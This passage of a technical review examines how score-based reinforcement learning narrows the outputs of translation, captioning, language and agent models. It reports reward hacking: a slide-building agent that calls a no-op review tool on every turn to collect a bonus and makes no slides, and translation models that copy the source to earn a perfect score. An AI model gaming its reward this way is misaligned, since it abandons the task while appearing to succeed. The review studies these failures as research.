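Pretraining also has a drawback. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, describe the stall in similar terms, as a policy that is stuck in a region of zero reward and generates gibberish. They acknowledge that starting from maximum likelihood is a common remedy, but argue that it keeps the generator close to the maximum likelihood solution, so reward training often brings only marginal gains.

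Their own method, GOLD, learns only from the human references, without sampling from the generator. It still starts from a generator trained by maximum likelihood. During further training, it gives more weight to reference words to which the generator already assigns high probability. On a task of writing questions about a passage, this raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10 and perplexity on unseen human questions from 29 to 158.

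GOLD was protected from a stall because it started from a pretrained generator, learned from human sentences, and did not have to search for a first reward. Even so, as its quality score improved, it gave much less probability to many of the words that people actually used. Pang and He consider this a reasonable trade-off because they want every output to be good and do not need the generator to cover everything a person might write. They report no collapse, and a higher perplexity is not a repeated pattern, but the result shows that a generator can become more selective even after a sound start. The single pattern that Lu and colleagues saw could have developed in the same way from a well-pretrained generator.

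## What score training does to pretrained translation and captioning models

Researchers nearly always pretrained translation and captioning models on human text before training them on scores, so their results show whether a pretrained generator's output still becomes less varied, and whether the score is the cause. The score may not be the cause, because a translation model can become more certain of its words, and even gain BLEU, when every translation receives the same reward.

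### BLEU against a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues trained a Transformer, the standard type of neural network for text, by maximum likelihood to translate German into English. They then continued training it with REINFORCE on sentences from the same collection, using the average BLEU of randomly completed translations as the reward. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, test BLEU rose to 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84.

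Training on BLEU also made the model's choices less varied. The average entropy of its next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, in which tokens that are already likely gain probability regardless of their reward. They suspect this effect produced at least part of the gain in BLEU.

They also simulated the choice of a single token. The model had one logit for each of 30,715 tokens, initialized from the pretrained translator. The reward was 2 for a target token, 1 for each of the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others. Over 100,000 updates, the entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, which means nearly all the probability was on one token. The target became the most likely token only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates.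 This is the same process as in the three-pattern example, but with starting probabilities from a real model.

The simulation exaggerates what happens in translation. It repeats the same choice 100,000 times, whereas a translation model is rarely trained on the same source sentence and opening words more than a few times. Its step size was also about a thousand times larger than is common in translation. An entropy of 2.82 is far from a collapse.

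Still, the real model changed in a way consistent with the simulation. Before training on BLEU, it ranked the reference translation's next token first in about two thirds of cases. In about half of the remaining cases, it ranked that token fourth or lower. Training moved some reference tokens from second place to first but produced little consistent change at lower ranks.

### How a constant reward sharpens a distribution

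When the reward is constant, the average update is zero, but individual sampled updates still move the model. The model drifts in the same way between equally good captions, except that a pretrained model often starts out giving one token a much higher probability than the others.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and either choice gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, sampling the likely token raises its probability from 0.90 to 0.92, and sampling the unlikely one lowers that probability to 0.60. The rise is nine times as likely as the drop, so the distribution usually gets sharper. In about 55% of runs, the first ten samples are all the likely token, which raises its probability to 0.97.

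Choshen and colleagues checked this with 10,000 distributions from the pretrained translator. A single update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85, and it was far more likely to raise the combined probability of the top ten tokens than to lower it.

A BLEU reward without a baseline contains a constant part too. If the translations of a sentence score between 0.25 and 0.35, every update includes a push of about 0.3 toward whatever the model just sampled. Only the remainder, at most 0.05 in either direction, depends on the quality of the translation. The constant part cancels on average, leaving the part that depends on quality, but over a short run the constant part can dominate.

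Chung and colleagues call an update "committal" if it reinforces whatever the policy just did. Variance alone does not explain why the baseline matters. When they compared two baselines that give the gradient exactly the same variance, the lower one sometimes drove the policy to a wrong option, while all 15 plotted runs with the higher one reached the best option. These runs used the natural policy gradient, but the researchers saw similar behavior with the ordinary policy gradient.

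A rise in BLEU after training on BLEU is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from the score. The natural control is the same training with a constant reward, which most papers on BLEU rewards from this period do not appear to include.

Choshen and colleagues cite a finding about sampled text as a reason to expect higher BLEU from a peakier model. Caccia and colleagues had found that a lower temperature improves such text at the cost of variety. But a system that always takes the most likely token gives the same translation at any temperature. Making the model peakier can change that system's output only if the change is uneven enough to alter which token is most likely. It can also matter in beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares their total probabilities. The experiment does not show which of these effects, if either, produced the extra 0.4 points.

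Constant rewards still cause problems in current language models. Their average update is zero only if the text is sampled from the same model that is being trained, and large systems often generate text with a slightly different version. The average update then pulls the model toward that version. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a constant to the advantage raises or lowers entropy depending on whether the sampling distribution is sharper or flatter than the model's. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that entropy also changes because of clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits the size of updates. Entropy increases when clipping limits updates that would lower a token's probability, and decreases when it limits updates that would raise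 it.

### A reply from a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison in a setting where the model had more to learn. They pretrained a German-to-English Transformer on WMT15, then used rewards to adapt it to IWSLT14, a collection of transcribed talks. During adaptation, the model received the German sentences and a BLEU score for each translation it sampled, but never the reference translations.

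The table gives the BLEU scores on the new collection, along with the average changes in the probabilities of the model's most likely token and the reference token.

| Training | BLEU | Most likely token | Reference token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 20.35 | – | – |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 | +0.400 | +0.095 |
| BLEU reward minus average | 24.53 | +0.428 | +0.103 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | +0.521 | −0.123 |

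The constant reward sharpened the model's output distribution the most, but it made the reference token less likely, and translation quality fell during training. The score in the table equals the pretrained model's, probably because the version selected on development data was the starting one. With a learning rate ten times lower, the constant reward raised the score by only 0.09 points.

This is strong evidence that the BLEU reward carried information the model could use. An average-reward baseline nearly doubled the gain, probably because it lets updates make a poor translation less likely. Rescaling the rewards to between −0.5 and 0.5 also helped, giving 23.50 with slightly less sharpening than the raw reward.

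Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the temperature at which the model sampled its training translations. The model trained at 0.8 ended up sharper and scored 23.82, while the one trained at 1.2 was less sharp and scored 21.58. Among models trained on BLEU, more sharpening went with better translation, as Choshen and colleagues would have expected. But the constant reward produced the sharpest model without improving its score, so sharpening alone cannot explain the improvement.

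Training on the reference translations gave 29.38, well above all of these methods. A related method that compares five sampled translations of each sentence did best among those using rewards, with 27.08.

### Why the two experiments differ

Choshen and colleagues trained on the collection that the model had already learned from, so the BLEU reward could add little new information. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer also used the same data, IWSLT14, for both pretraining and reward training, the gains nearly disappeared. BLEU was 34.12 before reward training, 34.24 after training on BLEU, 34.40 with the average-reward baseline and 34.13 with a constant reward. An informative reward still did better than a constant one, but the differences are so small that a slightly different setup could easily hide them.

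Researchers still disagree about the effect of subtracting a baseline from the reward. Choshen and colleagues report that their translation model stopped learning when they subtracted a constant that brought the expected reward to zero. They took this to mean that earlier gains had come from something other than the score. Kiegeland and Kreutzer got some of their best results with a baseline that had nearly the same purpose. They used a running average instead of a constant and scored whole sentences instead of averaging over random completions, but neither paper tests whether these differences matter.

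I find the domain experiment more convincing evidence on whether a model can learn from BLEU, because a constant reward failed where BLEU gained more than two points. The earlier experiment is a good reason to distrust gains of half a point on familiar data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that reward training would fail from a random start.

The two papers largely agree that score training narrows a model's output distribution. Every reward that Kiegeland and Kreutzer tried made the model sharper, including a constant reward. But a translation model can become sharper without collapsing, and neither paper reports a model that gave the same translation for every sentence.

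### What captioning scores overlook

Score training can narrow the output of a captioning model more than that of a translation model, because there are many good ways to describe a photograph. The studies here, from 2016 to 2022, used small models that learned captions mostly from COCO, a dataset with about five human captions per image. Current systems that describe images are far larger and learn from much more varied data.

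BLEU was soon joined by two scores designed for captions. CIDEr represents each caption as a list of its n-gram counts, giving more weight to n-grams that are rare in the dataset. For each length n from 1 to 4, it computes the cosine similarity between the generated caption c and a reference s:

CIDErₙ(c, s) = g(c) · g(s) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(s)‖)

Here g is the weighted list of counts for that length. The score is the average over the four lengths and all the references, usually multiplied by 10. SPICE ignores word order. It parses the captions into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, and measures how well the generated caption's graph matches that of the references.

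CIDEr can favor plain captions even though it gives rare phrases extra weight. Suppose we count only single words, all references contain the same two words of weight 1, and some also mention a rarer detail of weight 2. A caption scores 1 against a reference with the same words, and about 0.58 if only one of the two includes the detail. If two out of five references mention the detail, a caption with it averages 0.75 and one without it averages 0.83. In this example, including the detail raises the average score only if more than half of the references mention it.

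Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained one captioning model on several such scores in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016). They pretrained it by maximum likelihood, then switched to policy gradient for the whole sentence at once. They estimated the value of each word from several completions of the caption, as in SeqGAN. Their method was faster and more stable than MIXER's gradual switch, so switching gradually does not seem to be essential.

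| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.294 | 0.947 | 0.251 |
| BLEU-4 reward | 0.346 | 0.966 | 0.249 |
| CIDEr reward | 0.333 | 0.995 | 0.249 |
| SPICE plus CIDEr | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.251 |

The model trained on BLEU-4 had the highest BLEU-4 of all the systems Liu and colleagues list, but it improved CIDEr only a little and did slightly worse on METEOR, a word-matching score that also accepts synonyms. They report no collapse, but they print no captions from this model and do not measure how varied its captions are.

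The failure occurred with SPICE alone as the reward. For a photograph of a fire truck, the model wrote a long caption about a bus that included "on the street with a bus on the street in front of a bus". Other captions looped in the same way until they reached the 30-token limit. SPICE had correlated better with human judgments than the older scores, but only on captions that weren't optimized for it. Poor fluency doesn't lower the SPICE score as long as a parser can read the sentence, and naming the same bus again probably lowers it only a little, because the graph can merge repeated objects.

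Liu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a good score. It should give high marks to captions that people like, and it should not give high marks to captions that people don't like. SPICE met the first requirement but failed the second, which matters more when the score is a training reward. Corpus BLEU also fails the second when it gives a broken-off caption full marks.

Adding CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight, a combination called SPIDEr, removed the loops. The model now wrote "a red fire truck is on a city street". In a test with 492 images, the share of captions that human raters accepted was about 4 percentage points higher for this model than for one trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, although the second model scored higher on all of those measures. Raters accepted 38% of the captions from a model trained with maximum likelihood, significantly fewer than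 from either of the others. Training on the reward had therefore improved the captions, regardless of its effect on their variety.

### Ten captions for one photograph

Training on SPICE produced repetitive loops within a sentence. Training on CIDEr produced something closer to the single pattern that Lu and colleagues described, although each photograph had its own pattern.

Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like humans*, sampled ten captions per image from several models and measured how much they differed. Their measure, Self-CIDEr, computes CIDEr between every pair of captions and arranges the results in a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ, where m is the number of captions and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue:

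Self-CIDEr = −logₘ(√λ₁ / Σ √λᵢ)

The score is 0 for ten identical captions, because only one eigenvalue is above zero, and 1 for ten captions with nothing in common. Higher scores mean more variety, unlike with Self-BLEU. Across 100 images, the score's correlation with human ratings of variety was about 0.62.

For one photograph of a rainy street, a model trained on CIDEr wrote "a group of people walking in the rain with umbrellas" all ten times, for a Self-CIDEr diversity score of 0. Five human captions of the same photograph, which included details such as a man leaning out of a doorway, scored 0.970. For a photograph of a skateboarder, the model wrote "a person is doing a trick on a skateboard" six times and replaced "person" with "man" the other four times, for a score of 0.138. These captions follow a template with one changing noun, a form that the pattern in PG-BLEU may also have taken.

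A third photograph, of a woman playing a video game, can be used to compare training methods. Accuracy here is the average CIDEr score against the human captions.

| Training | Self-CIDEr | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.905 | 0.718 |
| Both, CIDEr weight 5 | 0.808 | 0.944 |
| Both, CIDEr weight 10 | 0.513 | 1.206 |
| CIDEr only | 0.273 | 1.296 |

Some of the varied captions from maximum likelihood were bad, such as "a holds with nintendo wii controller in hand". Some of the variety that CIDEr training removed was therefore error, and a variety score does not distinguish removing errors from losing useful detail. Human captions of the photograph scored 0.854, so captions can be both varied and correct.

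Wang and Chan chose these photographs as illustrations, but their averages over 5,000 test images follow the same trend. They say the captions that the CIDEr-trained model samples for an image are almost always the same.

### Raising the temperature does not undo it

If score training only sharpened the model's output distribution, sampling at a higher temperature should restore the lost diversity. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020) tested this in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* by sampling five captions per image at many temperatures, from models with and without CIDEr training.

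CIDEr training clearly improved single captions. For a Transformer, CIDEr rose from 1.131 to 1.298 and SPICE from 0.208 to 0.230. A higher temperature made the CIDEr-trained model's captions more varied, but at a given level of variety they were worse than those of a model trained only by maximum likelihood. The same was true with beam search and with methods that sample only from the most likely words, and the main result held on a second dataset, Flickr30k.

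They suggest this happens because CIDEr training gives a few words nearly all the probability and leaves the order of the rest unreliable, so a higher temperature brings in bad words along with good ones. Limiting the choice to the few most likely words helped, which fits this explanation, but not enough to match maximum likelihood training.

This result suggests that the peakiness effect is more than a change of temperature, because if training had only lowered the temperature, raising it again would restore the original distribution. The result does not show that the information in CIDEr caused the damage, however, since random drift from a constant reward would also disturb the ranking of rare words.

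### The same words for different photographs

In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) found that reward training also removes some of the variety between captions of different photographs. They show four photographs for which a reward-trained Transformer wrote exactly the same caption, leaving out details such as a boat being docked.

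They also counted the distinct words and captions that three models produced for 5,000 test images.

| Model | Words: maximum likelihood | Words: reward training | Captions: maximum likelihood | Captions: reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | 689 | 445 | 2,845 | 2,524 |
| UpDown | 878 | 577 | 3,126 | 3,103 |
| Transformer | 935 | 753 | 3,599 | 3,433 |

The captioning models' vocabulary shrank by between a fifth and a third, but the number of distinct captions fell by only 1% to 11%. The models still wrote different captions for different photographs, so they had not collapsed onto one sentence.

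Honda and colleagues attribute the loss to the peakiness effect. A model trained on human text gives frequent words most of the probability, so it mainly samples those words, and reward training then makes them even more frequent. In their reward-trained models, the five most likely words typically held 99% of the probability. A word like "docked" may therefore never be sampled, even when it describes a photograph perfectly.

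To test whether the missing words were the problem, the researchers retrained only the last layer of each model, which converts its internal features into word scores, for one pass through the human captions. The Transformer's vocabulary grew from 753 words to 1,458. A separate program that tried to find the right photograph from its caption succeeded 30.6% of the time, up from 26.6%. The rest of the network had evidently kept much of the information about details that the captions no longer mentioned.

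In the same search test, reward training harmed the older Att2in model more than the Transformer. Att2in's captions led to the right photograph 19.0% of the time after maximum likelihood training and 16.3% after reward training. The Transformer's rate was 26.5% after maximum likelihood training and almost exactly the same after reward training. The Transformer, the stronger model, seems to have made up for its smaller vocabulary by describing photographs more accurately.

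None of these captioning studies reports a run with a constant reward, so they separate the effect of the score from that of repeated sampling less cleanly than the translation experiments do. But the choice of reward clearly mattered. Wang and Chan compared CIDEr with a retrieval reward, which favored captions that let a program pick out the right photograph. Adding the retrieval reward gave models a larger vocabulary and more varied captions than CIDEr alone, but when its weight was too high, they began to repeat distinctive words within a caption. Peakiness may explain why a model settles on a few phrases, but it cannot explain why SPICE produced repeated mentions of buses, CIDEr a plain sentence about umbrellas, and the retrieval reward a string of unusual words.

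## Large language models trained on BLEU and other scores

Training on scores like BLEU made pretrained translation and captioning models less varied, but it did not make them repeat one sentence for every input. Large language models have much broader pretraining. Since 2025, several research groups have trained them on BLEU with GRPO, and their best models did well on a wide range of prompts, which a model that repeated one text could not have done.

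### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked whether BLEU agrees with human preferences. They took 889 prompts from a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, the reply with the higher BLEU matched people's choice 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences, reached 76.7% and 77.6%, and always picking the longer reply reached 65.1%. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a leading model gave over 72% agreement, but one from a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave 60.9%.

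Overlap with a good reference is some evidence of a good reply, probably because the reference contains the right facts in the requested form. For example, one prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in English and Ukrainian. The reply with the higher BLEU score shared the language labels and the figure of 6.1 billion with the reference.

Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, each with one reference answer. People wrote 45% of these answers and language models wrote the rest. For training, the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU. GRPO sampled eight replies to each prompt and rewarded each with its smoothed BLEU against that prompt's reference. Training went through the prompts once, in 1,250 updates.

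The table gives average scores out of 100 on four sets of test prompts, with another language model as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Maximum likelihood, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Maximum likelihood, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

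The random reward is a control, like the constant reward in the translation experiments. It barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains from BLEU came from information in the score. Training with BLEU worked almost as well as training with the reward model, and slightly better on Llama. But maximum likelihood training on the same reference answers for the same number of updates did as well or better on both Qwen models. BLEU is therefore a usable reward, but these results don't show that models learn more from the references by training on BLEU than by imitating them.

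Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them. They rated the BLEU-trained model's reply at least as good as the other in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

Chang and colleagues did not measure how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary. In their tests, they generated text by taking the most likely token at each step, which gives one reply per prompt. On creative tasks, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 after BLEU training and 67.2 after training with the reward model. These scores measure quality, so a model that told the same excellent story every time could score just as well.

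Chang and colleagues did find one pattern that spread across prompts. After BLEU training, the larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its replies with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 51.6%. After training with the reward model, the most common opener was "Sure!", at 35.2% and 70.6%. Both openers were rare before training, and they stayed rare in Llama. "Certainly!" appears in under 1% of the references, so BLEU cannot have rewarded it much. They think GRPO amplified a faint bias from pretraining. That would fit the drift between equally good captions, since one extra word in a reply of several hundred hardly changes its BLEU score, so the reward barely constrains how often the word appears.

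### BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR compared

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025), Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues used BLEU to train models that take speech as input and produce text. The models answered questions about audiobook passages and translated spoken English into German. Each example had its own reference.

On the questions, BLEU training raised a 2-billion-parameter model's BLEU from 27.74 to 44.90, compared with 40.88 for maximum likelihood training. On translation, the same model's score rose from 29.06 to 31.47 with BLEU training and to 30.50 with maximum likelihood. An 8-billion-parameter model's translation score fell from 32.48 to 31.62 after maximum likelihood training but rose to 35.08 with the BLEU reward.

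The researchers then trained the smaller model on the questions with five different rewards. The last column shows the average of six scores, including two versions of ROUGE and a neural similarity score that the table omits.

| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 44.90 | 64.88 | 68.48 | 65.77 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 64.76 | 60.65 | 63.35 |
| ROUGE-2 | 37.82 | 65.27 | 58.87 | 63.04 |
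| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 65.44 | 59.27 | 63.12 |
| METEOR | 37.69 | 62.63 | 70.25 | 63.89 |

Each model did best on the score it was trained on. The BLEU-trained model lost the least on the other scores, while the ROUGE-trained models scored six or seven points lower than it on BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues had seen a similar loss in summarization a decade earlier. As in the instruction-following experiment, none of these scores measures how varied the answers are.

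Several later systems combine BLEU with other rewards. *RVLF* (2025) uses a weighted sum of BLEU-4 and ROUGE to train a sign-language translator. In *Better Literary Translation* (2026), the reward is a learned quality score, usually between −3 and 3, plus 0.05 times BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, with a penalty for badly formatted output. Ten more BLEU points therefore raise the reward as much as half a point of learned quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compared rewards for translation between Tibetan and Chinese. A reward without BLEU gave the best result on similarity of meaning, which the paper attributes to BLEU tying the model too closely to the reference's wording.

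### Why these models need not collapse as PG-BLEU did

These experiments differ from PG-BLEU in at least four ways, and any of them could have prevented a collapse.

The difference with the clearest theoretical support is that each prompt has its own reference. One copied text can therefore no longer get the maximum score on every prompt, although a model that gives each prompt its own fixed answer still can. Neither Chang et al. nor Elmakies et al. report a comparison run in which all prompts shared one pool of references. Such a run, with the model and training otherwise unchanged, would test this explanation directly.

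The starting model is also much stronger. Chang and colleagues considered Llama-3.1-8B too weak to train on BLEU straight away, so they first trained it by maximum likelihood on all 50,000 prompts. Studies with other rewards confirm that the starting model matters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then on puzzles with a reward for correct solutions. The better a model predicted human games, the more puzzles it solved after the same amount of reward training, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models could master every step of a synthetic task and still learn nothing from rewards if they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples fixed this. Both results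 concern whether a model learns at all, not whether its output stays varied.

Training was also short. The instruction-following experiment used each prompt only once, so drift on any one prompt had no time to build up. PG-BLEU has no prompts, so every update acts on the same distribution and drift can build up. A habit such as "Certainly!" can also build up across prompts, because it can appear in all 40,000 sampled replies. Chang and colleagues did not report a longer run on BLEU that would show whether the narrowing continues.

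Only the fourth difference, the KL penalty, has been tested directly with a BLEU reward. Elmakies and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.04. A weight of 0.02 gave stable training, higher weights lowered the reward, and a weight of 0 "led to divergence", especially on the larger datasets. They print no samples or scores from the failed runs, so the model could have produced gibberish, a repeated answer or something else. The test is evidence that the penalty protects against unstable training, but it doesn't show how the penalty affects variety.

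### One format from a known mixture

With most language models, outsiders cannot tell whether reward training created a habit or amplified one from pretraining, because the pretraining data is secret. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got around this by pretraining small models from scratch. They mixed general mathematical text with up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognizable format:

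| Collection | Solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose |

They then used PPO to train the models on grade-school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format.

A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three collections, switched almost entirely to Python functions within the first pass over the problems, which is also when its accuracy rose fastest. The most common answer among 64 samples became correct about 5 percentage points more often. But pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 samples is correct, fell slightly toward the end, as the model lost a few solutions it used to find occasionally.

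The winning format depended on the mixture and on the model's size, and it was not always the most accurate one.

| Model | Collections | Winning format | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three | Python function | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | Python function | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged code | No |
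| 1 billion | All three | Prose | No |

In the second row, the model initially wrote tagged code 62% of the time and Python functions only 28%, but Python functions were more accurate and overtook tagged code. In the third row, the two formats started with similar shares and Python functions were again more accurate, but tagged code took over and overall accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reward training.

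The formula for fixed patterns cannot easily explain that failure. With only two formats of fixed accuracy, the better one always scores above the average, so exact updates favor it. In a real model, each format's accuracy changes during training, and extra passes over the tagged code may have made that format improve faster. Something similar may have happened in the billion-parameter model, where prose was initially the rarest format and not the most accurate. That model ended with higher accuracy than the small model pretrained on the same mixture, so converging on prose was hardly a mistake.

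The small models settled on one format whether the KL penalty had a weight of 0 or the usual 0.001. Under PPO, a weight of 0.01 preserved some prose answers and kept pass@64 stable at about the same accuracy. Under GRPO, the model converged on Python functions even at 0.01. The lack of a KL penalty, which made the speech models diverge, therefore does not explain why these models settled on one format.

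### A slide-making agent that stopped making slides

A much more damaging kind of repetition appears in Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as an agent that builds slide presentations. On each of up to 35 turns, the agent calls one of 14 tools, for example to search the web, create a slide or review the deck. The reward for a turn is

r = (Q_new − Q_old) + bonus

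Q is the quality of the deck, from 0 to 1. The bonus is 0.01 for a successful call, 0.1 for successfully finishing the deck and −0.02 for a failed call.

The quality terms across all turns sum to the final quality minus the initial quality, so an agent cannot collect reward for the same improvement twice. It can collect the bonus repeatedly, however, by calling review_deck, a tool that always succeeds and changes nothing. After 1,000 training steps, the agent called review_deck on all 35 turns, earned 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 and produced no slides.

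Producing good decks would have brought a much higher reward than the loop. After 200 steps, the same training run had produced an agent that finished 95.8% of its decks, with an average quality of 0.724, in about 22 turns. Starting from an empty deck with a quality of 0, that performance gives a total reward of roughly 1.0 if every call succeeds. The loop's reward was therefore far below the best available, and Kumar and Arunachalam reasonably describe the loop as a local optimum, although they did not test whether small changes to the agent would have lowered its reward.

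BLEU and the bonus share the weakness of giving full reward to the same caption or tool call however often it recurs. BLEU's clipping at least limits the reward for repetition within a sentence, but the slide reward had no comparable limit within an episode. However, a copied caption earns the maximum BLEU, whereas the agent received about a third of the reward that a good deck would have earned.

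The small bonus is probably only part of the explanation. The reward function used for the GRPO updates also subtracted 2 points for output that the program could not read and 1 point for a failed call. The logged training rewards never rose above 0, and Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the zeros to successful calls to review_deck. Unlike creating a slide, reviewing the deck cannot fail, so the loop avoided penalties even without the bonus.

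GRPO amplified small differences in reward. The researchers sampled only two outputs per prompt and computed each advantage by subtracting the pair's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. An output that scored barely higher than the other therefore got the same advantage as one that scored far higher. For example, with rewards of 0 and 0.01, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 0.7.

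The average training reward kept improving throughout the collapse, from about −0.95 at the start to around −0.1 after step 500. But deck quality fell from 0.724 at step 200 to 0 at step 300, when the agent made two useful calls and then reviewed the deck 33 times. Getting a useful agent from this run therefore required stopping early. Kumar and Arunachalam blame the missing KL penalty, the bonus and the groups of two, but they did not change these one at a time.

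### Measuring each kind of narrowing

A model that writes every solution as a Python function still solves the problem, and one that always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt may also be working well. The slide agent, however, had stopped doing its task. Researchers in 2026 have developed separate measurements for these cases, and a model can score well on one while failing another.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, start from an identity in information theory. If X is the prompt and Z is the text the model writes, then

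H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the entropy of all the model's output. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the text depends on the prompt, and H(Z | X) is the entropy that remains among replies to the same prompt. Suppose there are four equally common prompts and four possible replies. In bits, three simple models would have these values:

| Model | H(Z) | I(X; Z) | H(Z \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
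| A different fixed reply to each prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Any of the four replies at random, whatever the prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The same reply to every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models produce equally varied output overall, but only the first model's output depends on the prompt. Researchers who monitor only the entropy within each prompt would prefer the second model, whose behavior Wang and colleagues call template collapse. An unconditional generator has no prompt, so the mutual information between prompt and output is always zero, and a loss of variety can only appear as lower entropy.

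To estimate the mutual information, they take a batch of prompts and compute how probable the model finds each piece of its reasoning under every prompt. They then count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, this would happen 1.56% of the time if the reasoning didn't depend on the prompt. One of their mutual information estimates had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations. The models in *Echo Chamber* would probably pass this test, because a Python function about oranges is easy to match with a question about oranges. Detecting a shared format requires counting formats, as Zhao and colleagues did.

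Template collapse also has a different cause from ordinary sharpening. When the replies to a prompt earn similar rewards, the reward gives the model only a weak training signal, which the KL penalty and any entropy bonus outweigh. Wang and colleagues argue that because these terms act the same way on every prompt, they gradually erase the differences between its replies to different prompts. A KL penalty can therefore contribute to template collapse while protecting against ordinary sharpening.

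In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed measurements of variety among answers to one prompt. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the versions saved between training stages, and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. Their main measure is the average difference in meaning between answers. The table shows how much each stage changed it, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety. Preference training here means learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

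| Version | Maximum likelihood on example answers | Preference training | Reward training | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Reward training caused little of the average loss of variety. RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reward training, kept nearly all its variety, and the Think version regained a little during reward training without a KL penalty. The biggest drop came from maximum likelihood training. In theory, this method preserves the variety of its training data, but the example answers for Think came from just two other models.

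Grade-school word problems were a large exception to the averages. On these problems, reward training cost the Instruct version 37% of the pretrained model's variety. Some of the variety that models lose consists of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

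In the chess experiments, reward training raised the share of puzzles that models solved on the first attempt, but for the larger models the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed almost flat or fell slightly. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes found a correct move that had been very unlikely, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. The latter resembles the example where a common mediocre pattern crowds out a rare better one.

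Measures of variety can fail to detect a shortcut. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, studied translation models rewarded by a neural network that scores translations without a reference. For some language pairs, the model learned to copy the source sentence instead of translating it, and the network gave these copies a perfect score. Copies of different sentences differ from one another, and each depends completely on its prompt, so total entropy and mutual information would both be high.

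The same network also gave high scores to translations into the wrong language. On its scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation of a sentence that the model should have translated into Chinese. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a separate language detector on every output during evaluation and gave the lowest possible score to any in the wrong language.

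## Ways to keep outputs varied, and what they cost

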